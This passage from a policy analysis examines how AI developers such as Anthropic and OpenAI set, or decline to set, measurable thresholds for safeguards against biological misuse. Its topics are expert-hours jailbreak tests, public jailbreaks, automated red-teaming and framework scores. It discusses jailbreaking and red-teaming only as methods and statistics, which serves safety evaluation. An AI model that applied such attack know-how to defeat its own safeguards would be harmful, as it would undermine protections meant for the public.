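The weakest part is the link between the test result and risk. If novices took only five times as long as experts, or if attackers were willing to keep trying for 120 days on average, the same test result would mean that safeguards removed about 61% of the risk, not 81%. A developer would need evidence for both numbers before it could defend the 110-hour limit. It could measure the first by asking novices to break safeguards on a harmless topic, but it would have to get the second from studies of past plots.

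Passing the test would also be weak evidence about public jailbreaks, the route that Anthropic considers most important. If 1,000 equally skilled people each spent 110 hours on the released model, up to 100 of them might succeed even if the test result were accurate, and the jailbreak would become public if just one of them posted the method. An expert-hours KCI therefore needs a second threshold for the share of days with a public jailbreak and the length of the longest outage.

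Probably no system released in 2025 would have passed. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and needed only about seven hours for one of the better-protected ones. AISI often has inside information that this test would withhold, but 110 hours is a long time, and a system would fail if testers succeeded even once. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the safeguards were inadequate, or that the invented tolerance was too strict.

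Automation may soon make a limit measured in human hours obsolete. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with its biology bounties from April to September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

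Such a system could also solve much of the repeatability problem. A tester could run the same attacker with the same amount of computing power against every release, which is impossible with people, who learn and change jobs. But a developer that trains its classifiers against its own automated attacker would soon pass a test that uses that attacker, so an outside body would have to keep a separate one and update it as methods improve. The human sample would still help find kinds of attack that the software misses.

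### Why the developers set no number

Anthropic adopted a "largely qualitative" reading of its 2025 standard, under which it had to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It rejected two stricter readings, one requiring protection against every path, including unlikely ones, and the other requiring safeguards that work every time. It argued that the policy's own rules on repair and monitoring assume some failures, and that the drawbacks of extreme measures could outweigh their benefits.

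The argument against perfection is sound, but a numerical threshold does not have to demand perfection. Anthropic's better argument is that nobody has solid statistics for the underlying risk. The calculation behind the example specification supports this. Its unguarded risk of 1% a year matches Righetti's central estimate for a world with more capable AI and no further safeguards, but that estimate has a 90% interval from 0.15% to 13%. With a tolerance of 0.2%, safeguards would have to remove 80% of the risk at the central estimate, none at the low end and 98.5% at the high end. A company that published the 80% figure without that range would overstate what it knows.

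A company can set a threshold for something narrower than total risk and explain the judgement behind it. Anthropic's policy at the time asked it to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system was within the accepted range of risk. Anthropic listed what it would watch, including public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and participation in the bug bounty, but set no threshold for any of them. If a meaningful change could materially weaken its safety argument, the executive in charge of the policy would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The deadline is fixed, but Anthropic decides which changes are meaningful, and it described the possible responses as examples rather than commitments.

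OpenAI left even more to judgement. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also considered biological misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, reasoning that small-scale misuse would probably come to light before anything larger. This is a reason to accept a looser standard, but only if the developer notices the small cases.

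SaferAI, where Campos and Papadatos work, examined how common such vagueness is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

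They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% |

The last row covers risk tolerances and the thresholds that put them into practice, including key control indicators (KCIs). A company with weak governance could improve greatly by copying its competitors, but it would find few good KCI thresholds to copy. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for this kind of analysis may still need to be developed, which partly supports the developers' position.

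The scores are clearly biased, because the researchers took their criteria from SaferAI's framework. A company that rejects numerical tolerances on principle will score badly however carefully it reasons. The scores also measure written commitments, not what companies do. But the finding that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments does not depend on SaferAI's framework, and it is consistent with the difficulty of finding a pass mark in the 2025 launch documents.

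### Requirements in 2026

Anthropic has since moved further from fixed standards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, no longer includes a commitment to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. For biological weapons that novices could make, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but says it cannot guarantee doing so against attackers who keep adapting.

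The promise about classifiers resembles a KCI, since it sets a floor that Anthropic could test by running the same attacks on old and new systems. However, the policy does not specify which measure of robustness counts, and the floor does not rise as models improve. If a new model doubled the risk without safeguards in the example from 1% to 2%, safeguards would have to remove 90% of it instead of 80%. Classifiers exactly as robust as the old ones would satisfy Anthropic's promise, but the remaining risk would exceed the tolerance.

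When Anthropic (2026) introduced this generation of the policy in February, it said that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy requires each report to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, but does not set a unit or a limit for that risk. It also requires Anthropic to explain why its models' benefits justify the risks. Readers can therefore see more of the company's reasoning than in 2025, but they still have no number to check it against.

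Anthropic does set measurable goals for some safety work. One was for its automated red-teaming system to match or exceed all the company's bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks by January 2027. The system met that goal, and the result was published. But the goal measured how well Anthropic finds weaknesses, and the company could meet it even if its classifiers had many.

Official guidance also lets the developer set the target. Under the AI Security Institute's principles, a developer could state its requirement as a key control indicator, as the example safety case does, or as a sentence about significant obstacles.

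The law now gives companies' frameworks more weight. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. In describing the two regimes, Stelling and colleagues mention no minimum block rate, number of attack hours or other measured level of protection.

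SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines could discourage companies from adopting key control indicators voluntarily, because a prosecutor can check a promise to withstand 29 attackers for 110 hours more easily than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Regulators could remove this disincentive by requiring every large developer to state a measured threshold, even if they let each company choose and justify its own.
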